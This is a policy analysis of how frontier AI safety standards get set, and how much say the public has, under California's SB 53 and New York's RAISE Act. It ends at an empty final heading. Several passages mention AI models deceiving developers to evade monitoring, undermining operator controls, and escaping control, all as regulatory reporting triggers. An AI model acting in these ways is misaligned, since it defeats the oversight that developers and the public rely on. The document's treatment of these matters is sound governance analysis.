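# Public participation when regulatory agencies set technical safety standards for frontier AI

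## Who writes AI safety standards, and what participation means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on very broad data, and other people then adapt them to a wide range of tasks. Several legislatures have begun to regulate the developers, out of concern that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that its operators might lose control of it. These laws tend to set general duties without specifying which tests a developer must run or which results are bad enough to stop a release. Regulatory agencies, standards bodies and the developers themselves settle those details in later documents. Public participation here means every arrangement through which people outside the agency can influence those documents.

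Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and much fuller definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the duties they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too loose for a regulator and suggested training computation as a first proxy, with a figure of 10^26 operations, which perhaps no model had then reached. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses the same figure in its definition of a frontier model (unofficial copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

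### One duty, five documents

Suppose a legislature wants developers to "test the model for dangerous capabilities before release". Five kinds of document can carry that duty.

| Document | Who writes it | How far it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Fully, on every developer it covers | The legislature, by passing another act |
| Binding rule | An agency, usually after a compulsory comment period | Fully, within the powers that the statute grants | The agency, usually by the same procedure |
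| Guidance | An agency | No force of law; shows how the agency reads the law or means to use its discretion | The agency, often quickly |
| Technical standard | Committees of a mostly private standards body, such as ISO | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | The same committees |
| Company safety framework | The developer | As a promise, unless a statute obliges the developer to keep it | The developer |

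The statute might contain little more than those eight words. A binding rule could then define "release" and list the capabilities, such as help with biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks. The agency could explain in guidance what it will accept as a serious test, for instance that testers must try hard to draw out everything the model can do. A technical standard could fix the protocol, such as how many volunteers attempt a task with and without the model, what training they have, and how judges score them. The company's own document would state which test result would lead the company to hold the model back.

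In practice, the chain from statute to company document can skip steps, and under California's SB 53 it is almost direct. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards and how it sets its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards or duties. The legislature defined the catastrophe that the thresholds should guard against (roughly, a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage), but each developer chooses its own thresholds. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.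 The section on frameworks gives outsiders no right to comment beforehand. New York has its own statute, the RAISE Act.

Developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks, in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the twelve published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI undertook not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Microsoft described its thresholds in words, for flexibility, while xAI relied on numerical benchmarks. SB 53 leaves that choice to the company. The European Union's voluntary code of practice is slightly stricter, requiring the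 risk tiers that signatories define to be measurable.

The federal chain in the United States has no statute at the top. Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report that the developer Anthropic was showing legislators its own draft. Under that draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, the same figures as in California's definition. Such lobbying is common, and Anthropic told Reuters that the draft followed proposals it had already published. But it means that a developer can help shape the statute as well as the framework at the other end of the chain.

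Agencies with no frontier AI statute to enforce can also publish advice. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, acting without instruction, undermine the controls their operators have set. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST held a workshop on the subject in May and that members of a task group in a consortium within NIST gave feedback on the document. So some outsiders had a say, but they already belonged to a specialist body.

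### Why legislatures leave the details open

The usual explanation is that nobody knows enough to write the details into law. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no robust, comprehensive set of methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and they gave reasons to expect the difficulty to last. A general-purpose model can do so many things that testers cannot try them all. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, though researchers dispute this. Users also find new abilities after release, through better prompts, added tools or further training on specialized data. A statute with a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulating too early could lock in the wrong requirements. Developers' experience supports this, since Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework by December 2025, little more than two years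 after the first company piloted one.

This is a good argument for keeping test protocols out of statutes, but a weaker one for treating everything in the later documents as technical. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help, compared with 10 of 100 without it. Biologists can judge whether the trial was sound, but they have no special authority over whether the difference is too large to permit, which depends on how much risk people should bear in return for a useful product. The person who writes a threshold makes both judgements.

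Anderljung and colleagues proposed a standing process for writing standards with a range of participants. Developers would first pilot safety practices with civil society groups and academics. The practices that worked would become national and then international standards, and eventually perhaps legal requirements. At a minimum, the process should include AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives, and open requests for comment could bring in others. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the plan gives developers a large part in the first draft. That role is defensible because developers know the models best, but it also lets them settle much of what later readers will argue about.

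California has followed part of this path. Its legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and then made them compulsory. It did not wait for the middle step, in which a mixed group turns company practice into a common standard.

### Who counts as the public

The people in such a mixed group are usually called stakeholders, a word that can cover almost anyone. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, quote an engineering standard that defines a stakeholder as any individual or organisation with a "right, share, claim, or interest" in a system. Under that definition, everyone is a stakeholder in a model that could contribute to a pandemic. When designing a participation process, it is more useful to distinguish between the general public, the communities that would bear a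 particular harm, and organised stakeholders.

The general public will live with the risks and benefits of frontier AI, but most of its members have no organisation to speak for them and no opinion about test protocols. A community that would bear a particular harm is easier to picture. If the capability under test is cyberattack, for example, it might be the patients of hospitals with poor computer security, who may know things about the damage that no model developer knows. For some frontier risks, though, the community is hard to identify in advance. Nobody can say, for instance, where an engineered pathogen would spread first. Organised stakeholders, such as developers, trade associations, advocacy groups and university centres, can pay someone to read the draft standard.

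An agency that invites "stakeholders" will tend to hear from organised ones. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from 2027, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model, taking account of input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list is open-ended, but an official could plausibly satisfy it by consulting only the groups it names. Money is a major reason organised groups are heard more, as one anecdote illustrates. In the discussion below Bammer's *Stakeholder engagement* (2022), a researcher who had also worked on public participation for an environmental regulator recalled that several community groups could not join a recent design project because the organisers had no funds to pay for their time, while people with salaried posts in government and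 other organisations took part.

### From hearing about a standard to deciding it

Whom an agency involves and what it allows them to do are separate questions. The classic treatment of the second is *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials claim the support of residents who had no influence on the plans.

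Sherry Arnstein did not count the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation, manipulation and therapy, as participation. In manipulation, officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees. In therapy, they treat people's grievances as a condition to cure. She called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because people hear, speak and at best advise, while officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs give citizens real power. In a partnership, citizens and officials share decisions under ground rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, citizens have the dominant say over a particular plan. With citizen control, they run the programme.

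Four levels of participation are enough for the testing duty. An agency informs people when it publishes finished guidance on how to test, and consults them when it publishes a draft and accepts comments. People draft jointly with the agency when they sit in the group that writes the text, and they decide when the text cannot take effect without their agreement. If the agency may rewrite the group's text afterwards, the members have only given advice, and Arnstein would have put them on the placation rung. Her example of a working partnership was Philadelphia, where a residents' organisation held five of eleven seats on the policy committee and received over $20,000 a month, which it used partly to pay its own planners and organisers. It could also hold up any plan until the parties had negotiated their differences, but the city council kept the final veto, as federal law required.

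Consultation is the level of participation that agencies use most readily, but Arnstein thought that on its own it was a sham, since nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. In New Haven, 300 mostly hostile residents asked officials why they had had no part in writing a funding proposal. The officials asked for a show of hands on each item and called the evening participation in planning. But her article also describes a case in Denver where residents with little formal power changed a plan through what they knew. Planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions.

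Tritter and McCallum (2006) later raised a similar objection in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, drawing on research on health services. They argued that the ladder looks only at power, and so ignores the different kinds of knowledge that professionals and lay people bring and the fact that some people value taking part for its own sake. Practitioners have made a related adjustment. As Bammer explains, the International Association for Public Participation uses a spectrum of five levels (inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower), any of which may be legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and public concern in the case. Each level comes with a promise to the public about what their contribution can achieve.

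The objection to Arnstein is right about the test protocols in safety standards. A virologist who spots a flaw in a biological test needs an official who will listen, and a vote would add little. Thresholds are different because people may disagree about whose risk counts, and better information will not necessarily settle that. Arnstein's question of who can change the outcome therefore still matters for thresholds.

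### Reasons for and against participation

Advocates of participation tend to give legitimacy as their first reason. Unelected officials and companies with money at stake are deciding how much danger other people will live with, and those people have better grounds to accept the decision if they had some part in it.

A second reason for participation is that outsiders have information the agency lacks. Developers know their models, and hospital engineers know which systems would fail. Kallina and colleagues reviewed 56 documents of advice on responsible AI from 29 organisations. The organisations expected involvement to help in anticipating risks and understanding the setting in which a system operates, and also to rebalance decision-making power, build trust and enable public scrutiny. These are hopes rather than measured results, and they concern the development of AI systems. An agency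 writing a standard is in a different position from a company building a product.

Participation may also limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator systematically favours the interests of those it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a regulator that understands less than the industry comes to depend on the industry's account, and they suggested involving a wide array of interest groups in rulemaking as one safeguard. The concern has some basis in the United States. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* that the federal centre for assessing AI models had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. For cars, by contrast, government researchers run crash tests, share the data with the public and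 prescribe national safety standards.

Participation also causes delay and costs money. A consultation that takes months may produce guidance for models that developers have already replaced. Meetings, translation into plain language and payment for people's time use money and staff that a small agency could spend on testing. Arnstein, who favoured shifting power to citizens, reported the complaint that community control was more expensive, less efficient and incompatible with professionalism, and wrote that such arguments were "not to be taken lightly".

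Critics also point to the public's lack of expertise. Most people cannot tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full abilities, and answering badly informed comments still takes officials' time. Some people would rather not be asked. The former employee of a regulator who commented on Bammer had often heard inside government that citizens may just want officials to do their job well and resist vested interests. The objection about expertise is strong when the agency is asking about a scoring protocol and much weaker when it is asking how much risk a threshold should permit.

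The argument that public participation protects against regulatory capture depends on who takes part. If developers send most of the comments and fill most of the committee seats, an open process gives them another way to influence the regulator.

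## What delegation does to public involvement

When a legislature delegates, it gives an agency the power to decide what the statute leaves open. This moves those decisions from an institution most people roughly understand to one few of them ever look at. How much involvement the public loses depends on how much it had in the legislature's decisions.

On paper, a legislature offers many opportunities for public involvement. Elected members put their names to bills, committees hear witnesses in public, members can propose amendments, and votes go on record. Suppose a bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A member who finds that too lax can move to replace 50 with 10, and the members who prefer 50 then have to vote against her publicly. Voters can follow that argument, and remember it at the next election, without knowing how a language model works.

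Lawmaking is messier in practice, as New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she issued a memorandum with it criticizing the bill for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", and announced that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amending act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the main article with one much closer to California's law. The public's elected representatives had to pass the replacement too. But the wording that people had spent 2025 arguing over was replaced about three months after Hochul signed it.

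### What the public keeps and loses

After delegation, elected members can still question officials, cut the agency's budget or amend the statute, but they no longer make the decisions themselves. Before the agency adopts a binding rule, the law usually requires it to let outsiders comment. The agency may also invite comments on guidance, though it often has no duty to. Outsiders can request documents under a public records law, and some can go to court.

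People can use any of these routes only if they notice the decision first, and often nobody does. An agency can set a deadline by editing a web page, which is less likely to make the news than a vote on a bill. Agencies also tend to write in the vocabulary of the people who must comply, so an outsider who finds the page may not see why it matters.

A subtler loss occurs when an agency presents a value choice as a measurement. Under the RAISE Act, developers must report a model that deceives them in order to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone has to decide how much of an increase is material. Suppose state guidance called for a report once a model had evaded monitoring in more than one run in a thousand. That threshold would be a decision about how much hidden misbehaviour the state wants to hear about,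 but it would look like a technical finding, and readers would have to recognise it as a decision before they could object to it. Legislatures do this as well. The threshold of 10^26 training operations in the New York and California statutes determines which companies have any duties at all, though it looks purely technical.

Delegation can also make it easier for outsiders to take part. A legislature may not return to a subject for years, but an agency works on it continuously, so someone who finds a flaw in its guidance can write to it immediately. Agencies that make binding rules normally have to publish their reasons and respond to comments, which legislators don't have to do after a vote. Because agencies can revise guidance quickly, people who lose an argument can soon try again.

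How much outsiders benefit from delegation depends on how it is designed. Frequent revision helps those who can take part repeatedly, and a developer with permanent policy staff will find a fifth consultation much easier than a patients' group will. Agencies reliably give written reasons only when a law requires them to. The RAISE Act, like California's law, requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but it places no such requirement on the state office that issues guidance to them.

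### Diffuse risk and concentrated interests

Public involvement is hard to achieve for frontier AI because the risks are spread so widely. People who live beside a proposed chemical plant know it would affect them, and they can easily meet. An engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack threatens nearly everyone, so no particular community has a strong reason to organise. The regulated companies, by contrast, are few, rich and easily identified. METR's comparison of published safety frameworks covered only twelve companies.

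Suppose a stricter reporting rule would spare a state's 20 million residents $20 million a year in expected harm and cost five developers $2 million a year each. The rule is worth having because it saves twice what it costs. But the average resident gains only one dollar a year from it, too little to justify spending ten minutes reading a draft. Each developer could sensibly spend $200,000 on lawyers to defeat the rule, because doing so would save it $2 million a year. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little.

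This problem exists in legislatures too, where developers lobby hard. Elections reduce it, however, because they also count the votes of people who care only slightly and haven't studied the issue. A voter who vaguely wants AI companies tightly regulated can act on that wish every few years with almost no effort, whereas an agency accepting comments on a draft hears only from people who have read it. Delegation therefore removes the kind of participation that is easiest for a diffuse public, leaving the kind that suits developers.

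This argument has limits. Advocacy groups and academics do speak about catastrophic risk, although nobody elected them and most depend on donors or grants. Developers compete and may give an agency conflicting advice, which helps it spot self-serving arguments. Some harms would fall harder on identifiable groups, such as patients in badly protected hospitals. A disaster would lead its victims to organise, but only after the standard had failed. Still, an agency that publishes a draft threshold and hears from five developers and one university has learned very little about what the public thinks, and it should not treat the public's silence as consent.

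### What New York's legislature fixed

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended statute itself settles several large questions. (The text used here is the Assembly's print on the New York State Senate's website, but Hochul signed the Senate's version.)

The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as California: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack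 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

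Under the New York statute, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. As written, a developer could have a frontier model stolen and not have to file an incident report with the state until someone was hurt or killed. That definition seems too narrow to me. New Yorkers who agree know whom to ask for a change, because their representatives passed the statute and can amend it.

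### What it left to DIGIT

Most of the remaining work falls to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The statute gives it four main areas of discretion:

- **Further duties.** DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after an incident and a duty to send safety frameworks to the office.
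- **The schedule for internal-use summaries.** A large developer must summarise for DIGIT, every three months, any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The developer may request another reasonable schedule, which applies if DIGIT agrees.
- **Registration.** DIGIT decides the form of the disclosure statement that large developers must file, and can ask for information beyond the ownership and contact details that the statute lists.
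- **Federal substitutes.** By regulation, DIGIT may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting duty, provided that its requirements are equivalent or stricter.

The schedule for summaries shows how the public can drop out of a decision. The developer and DIGIT agree on it between themselves, and the Act gives nobody else a say. Nor does the Act require DIGIT to publish the agreement or its reasons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already advises large developers to consider whether less frequent summaries would be in their interest. DIGIT may have good reasons to agree to them, for instance if a company has barely changed how it uses its models. But internal use is the part of a developer's work that outsiders are least able to observe, so unless DIGIT publishes the agreement or its reasons, they have no way to judge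 whether the state is checking often enough.

The power to add duties matters more. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The governor has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT probably could not impose one under this Act, because the extra requirements that the text expressly allows concern reporting and publication. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism would affect every user of a model, so it is worth waiting for a recorded vote.

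Large developers, not the legislature or DIGIT, make the choice that most affects safety. As in California, each defines its own capability thresholds in a framework that it must publish and follow. DIGIT could perhaps make rules about how companies explain their thresholds, but nothing in the text clearly allows it to replace them with its own. New Yorkers therefore have even less influence over the thresholds than they would under ordinary delegation to an agency, because a company doesn't have to take public comment or get an official's approval.

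### Guidance without a comment round

DIGIT has had to work fast. On 21 September 2026, Spangler reported that it had made its first full-time hire. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, the state opened the portal where OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The department has also published guidance explaining when the 72-hour reporting period starts and that an urgent warning to the police does not replace the report to the state. Both points largely follow the statute, but the guidance adds some detail of its own. For example, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide for companies, developers must file each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter.

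The Act does not require DIGIT to publish draft guidance or accept comments on it. The National Law Review's guide, Infobae's report and the other coverage of the launch do not mention a consultation. The department may have spoken to developers or others informally, but if it did, outsiders cannot tell who took part or what changed as a result.

The harm so far is slight. Few people would have had useful views on whether a summary should be due 30 or 45 days after the quarter ends, and a consultation could have left developers without instructions on the day the law took effect. The harm would be greater if DIGIT used the same procedure to explain when a deceptive model "materially" increases risk, or what a summary of internal risk must contain. An office could reasonably skip consultation on filing dates and still consult on those questions, but the Act leaves that distinction to DIGIT.

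Funding need not prevent public consultation, because large developers could pay for it. The Act requires them to pay proportionate shares of the costs of administering it, and the wording ("all direct and indirect costs") seems broad enough to include consultation. Fees from regulated firms can make a regulator anxious to please them, but the statute imposes this charge, so a developer cannot simply withhold its share when it dislikes a rule.

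### What outsiders can see and do

People arguing for a better reporting rule would want to know what developers have reported, but the Act exempts critical safety incident reports and reports on internal-use risk from New York's public records law. The exemption still applies if DIGIT shares a report with another government body. As worded, it does not cover everything in DIGIT's files. A journalist could still request, for example, letters in which a developer asked for a lighter reporting schedule, though other exceptions in the records law might block the request.

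From January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and any recommended changes to the Act. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees, but the Act does not require DIGIT to publish it. For at least the first year, members of the public will therefore have no official figures to support an argument that the definition of an incident is too narrow or the deadline too short. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform. More officials could then learn from the reports, but the public would gain no access to them.

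Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but they must explain why the event qualifies as one, which is hard to do from outside the company. DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Some difference is understandable, because a public form will attract complaints about wrong or rude chatbot answers, but the Act could have required the office at least to count the credible reports it received. Developers must also provide a contact channel for the public, though they have no duty to reply. The public cannot sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

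The state has added some independent expertise. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The trade publication The Paypers reported that the center would evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. Its researchers will examine questions including whether systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

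The public otherwise lacks people with the time and skill to read a framework closely and find its weak points, and the centre could provide them. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the Act allows companies to redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The centre will also see a framework only after the developer has chosen its thresholds. Nobody chose the centre's scientists to represent New Yorkers, and a favourable review from them would not settle whether the public accepts the risk. The Act's provisions on frameworks give the centre no formal role, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do about an unfavourable review.

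### California, Illinois and the federal government

California's SB 53 closely resembles the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The more important difference for participation is that SB 53 gives its agency no broad power to make rules.

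California's approach keeps more decisions in the legislature. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, and legislators have to vote on them. The department must take stakeholders into account when preparing its recommendations, but the statute does not list consumer or patient groups among them. New York's DIGIT also sends the legislature recommended changes, but the RAISE Act does not require it to consult anyone first.

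Delegation could still give New Yorkers an opportunity that Californians lack. If the reporting duty proves too weak, Californians must persuade the legislature to amend the statute. New Yorkers can ask DIGIT for a new rule, and a binding rule would normally come with a comment period. They would lose that opportunity if DIGIT put the same material into guidance without seeking public comment.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reported that it resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits of safety compliance. These audits give the public an independent check on what companies say about their own compliance. But auditors check whether a developer has met its obligations, and someone else still has to judge whether those obligations are demanding enough.

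Federal action could remove these state arrangements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that President Trump's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state laws on AI development. Congress had passed no such law by October 2026, when Anthropic was circulating its own draft. If it does, New Yorkers could lose their route to DIGIT, and any replacement would depend on whether the federal statute gave the public a part in setting standards.

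The table sets out where the two state laws leave each kind of decision.

| | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the statute | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; incident reports within 72 hours | The same figures for computation, revenue and catastrophe; incident reports within 15 days |
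| Left to an agency | Implementing rules; further reporting or publication duties; alternative schedules for internal-use summaries; the form of registration | Yearly advice on definitions; no broad rulemaking power |
| Left to the developer | Capability thresholds and the rest of the safety framework | The same |
| Open to public view | Frameworks, reasons for material changes and transparency reports, with redactions; a list of registered developers | Frameworks, reasons for material changes and transparency reports |
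| Outside influence on the text | No comment step for guidance in the Act; binding rules would normally bring one | Stakeholder input into the advice on definitions; no right to comment on frameworks beforehand |

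## Choosing between a binding rule and guidance

DIGIT could publish its guidance on incident reports without a comment round because New York law normally requires one only for binding rules. So when an agency chooses between a binding rule and guidance, it also decides whether the public has a right to comment, even if officials make the choice mainly to save time.

### What section 553 requires

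Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the main law for US federal agencies. An agency proposing a binding rule must publish a notice and let anyone send in written data, views or arguments. It must publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule, and courts expect it to answer significant comments. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", such as an emergency.

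The exemption that matters most for AI standards covers interpretive rules and policy statements, which together make up guidance. The definitions still come from a 1947 Justice Department manual. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, repeats them in its draft *Statement of Principles for Agency Guidance Documents* (2024). An agency uses an interpretive rule to tell the public how it reads a statute or regulation, and a policy statement to tell the public how it plans to use its discretion. Suppose a statute required developers to report "serious" incidents. The agency could explain in an interpretive rule that it takes "serious" to include the theft of a model, and in a policy statement that it will investigate thefts first.

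Congress could exempt guidance from public comment because guidance lacks the force of law. A company that disagrees with it can, in theory, do something else and defend that choice when the agency objects. The argument then takes place in the individual case instead of during a comment period.

The Supreme Court decided how far the exemption reaches in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In 2006 the Department of Labor had told employers that typical mortgage-loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it issued the opposite interpretation without a comment period. An employers' association sued, relying on decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that required notice and comment when an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the association. It held that because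 an agency does not need notice and comment to issue an interpretive rule, it does not need them to revise one. An agency that interpreted its regulations in 2027 as requiring developers to retest every heavily fine-tuned model could therefore withdraw that interpretation in 2028 without seeking public comment.

Guidance is also harder to challenge in court. Judges generally review only "final" agency action, meaning action that settles someone's rights or duties or has direct legal consequences, and an agency can argue that guidance does neither because it has no legal force. Companies have sometimes won by showing that an agency treated its guidance as binding. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) lists three such cases from 1999 to 2002. In one of them, *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, the judges described a familiar pattern in which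 a broad statute is followed by vague regulations and then by hundreds of pages of guidance, until "law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation".

Someone who thinks guidance is too lax has a worse chance in court than the power company had. She must show that the guidance injures her in particular, which is difficult when the injury is a slightly higher risk of a pandemic. Courts also generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a given case.

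### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

The best evidence on whether guidance binds in practice comes from the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, who interviewed 135 people for the Administrative Conference in 2016 and 2017. In *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process*, Parrillo (2018) told a congressional committee that firms often feel strong pressure to follow guidance, and that officials seldom intend that pressure. He found his interviewees by asking each for more names, and nearly half worked in industry, while only 19% worked in advocacy groups or unions. The interviews are therefore useful for learning how the pressure works, but the sample is a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

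Parrillo traced the pressure to follow guidance to four features of a regulatory system, some of which are present in frontier AI. A firm that needs an agency's approval before it can sell something will follow whatever the agency seems to want, but neither New York nor California requires approval before a model's release. Firms also follow guidance when an agency watches them continuously, because every firm will eventually violate a complicated law and then want the agency's goodwill. DIGIT's oversight will be close to this, since it will receive registrations, incident reports and regular risk summaries from the same few developers. Compliance officers add pressure from inside the firm because good relations with the regulator help their careers.

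Parrillo warned against assuming that firms follow guidance because they fear enforcement, though that is the most obvious reason. That fear depends on the chance of getting caught, the cost of the proceedings and the size of the penalty. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, though a public accusation might hurt more. His interviewees indicated that firms were less likely to follow guidance where all four features were weak, as in workplace-safety regulation of most employers. Developers will probably follow DIGIT's guidance mainly to stay on good terms with the regulator. If a state later required approval before release, the same guidance would bind developers almost as tightly as a rule.

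An agency could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but it has reasons to refuse. When one firm gets special treatment, competitors complain and then ask for the same, and each request takes staff time. A former senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that staff who apply guidance rigidly "feel stuck". Parrillo proposes that the agency publish a reason for every exception and then offer the same exception to everyone in the same position. That would suit DIGIT's power to agree lighter reporting schedules with individual developers.

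### What the protected public loses

Most complaints in this debate are made on behalf of regulated firms. In *Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries*, Mendelson argues that the people a regulation is meant to protect lose more than the firms do when an agency replaces a rule with guidance. She notes that guidance often changes how firms behave, even when the agency says it is not binding.

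Suppose an agency advises developers that 20 hours of expert attempts are enough to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A developer who finds this excessive can call the agency and propose a cheaper test. If the agency says no, the developer can run the cheaper test anyway and defend it if the agency brings a case. Patients of a hospital with weak cybersecurity who think 20 hours is far too little have no proceeding in which to object, because a developer that follows the advice will never face one over it.

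Parrillo reached a similar conclusion about guidance that favours industry. The courts' usual remedy is to require the agency to stay open to treating a firm more strictly in an individual case, but in most such cases nobody asks it to. He thought agencies should instead seek the views of the groups that regulation is meant to protect when they write or revise the guidance, which is also the kind of participation that groups with little money can best afford. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019), the Administrative Conference of the United States likewise told agencies that people outside the regulated industry will often have no other chance to be heard.

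The argument is weaker for guidance that tightens a standard, because the protected public benefits without taking part. It also assumes that a comment period on a binding rule matters a good deal, which some administrative lawyers doubt. Murphy (2012) wrote that agencies make most decisions well before they publish a proposal, and that the comment process serves almost entirely to build a record for the courts. If so, the patients lose less than section 553 suggests. But the record still has some value to them, because an agency has a reason to take an awkward comment seriously if it knows a judge may read its answer.

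### The agencies' reply

Agencies answer that if every piece of advice needed a long procedure, they would give less of it. Without guidance, there is often no general policy and officials decide each case as it comes, which Parrillo considered the worst outcome for transparency. A former Securities and Exchange Commission official recalled spending 30 hours a week answering companies' questions by phone. The answers were inconsistent, and companies that didn't call didn't get them. An executive at a drug manufacturer could see the case for binding rules in the abstract, but preferred guidance to waiting "twenty years" for a rule.

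People who want more participation in AI standards have reason to worry when agencies give advice privately instead of publishing guidance. If a developer asks whether a near miss counts as an incident and an official answers by email, the public cannot comment on the answer and probably won't know that it exists. If the agency publishes guidance, people can read and criticise it even without a comment period.

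But the reply works much better against full rulemaking than against a short comment period. Parrillo himself observed that voluntary notice and comment on guidance usually takes much less time and far fewer resources than full rulemaking, because the agency need not prepare the same economic analysis or write long responses to comments in anticipation of a lawsuit. He documented a different problem at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes drafts, lacks the staff to work through all the comments, and leaves some drafts unfinished indefinitely. Firms may then follow a draft as a sign of what the FDA wants, which defeats the purpose of asking for comments. They also can't tell whether a draft is stuck because the staff are busy or because they disagree.

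### Ways to add participation to guidance

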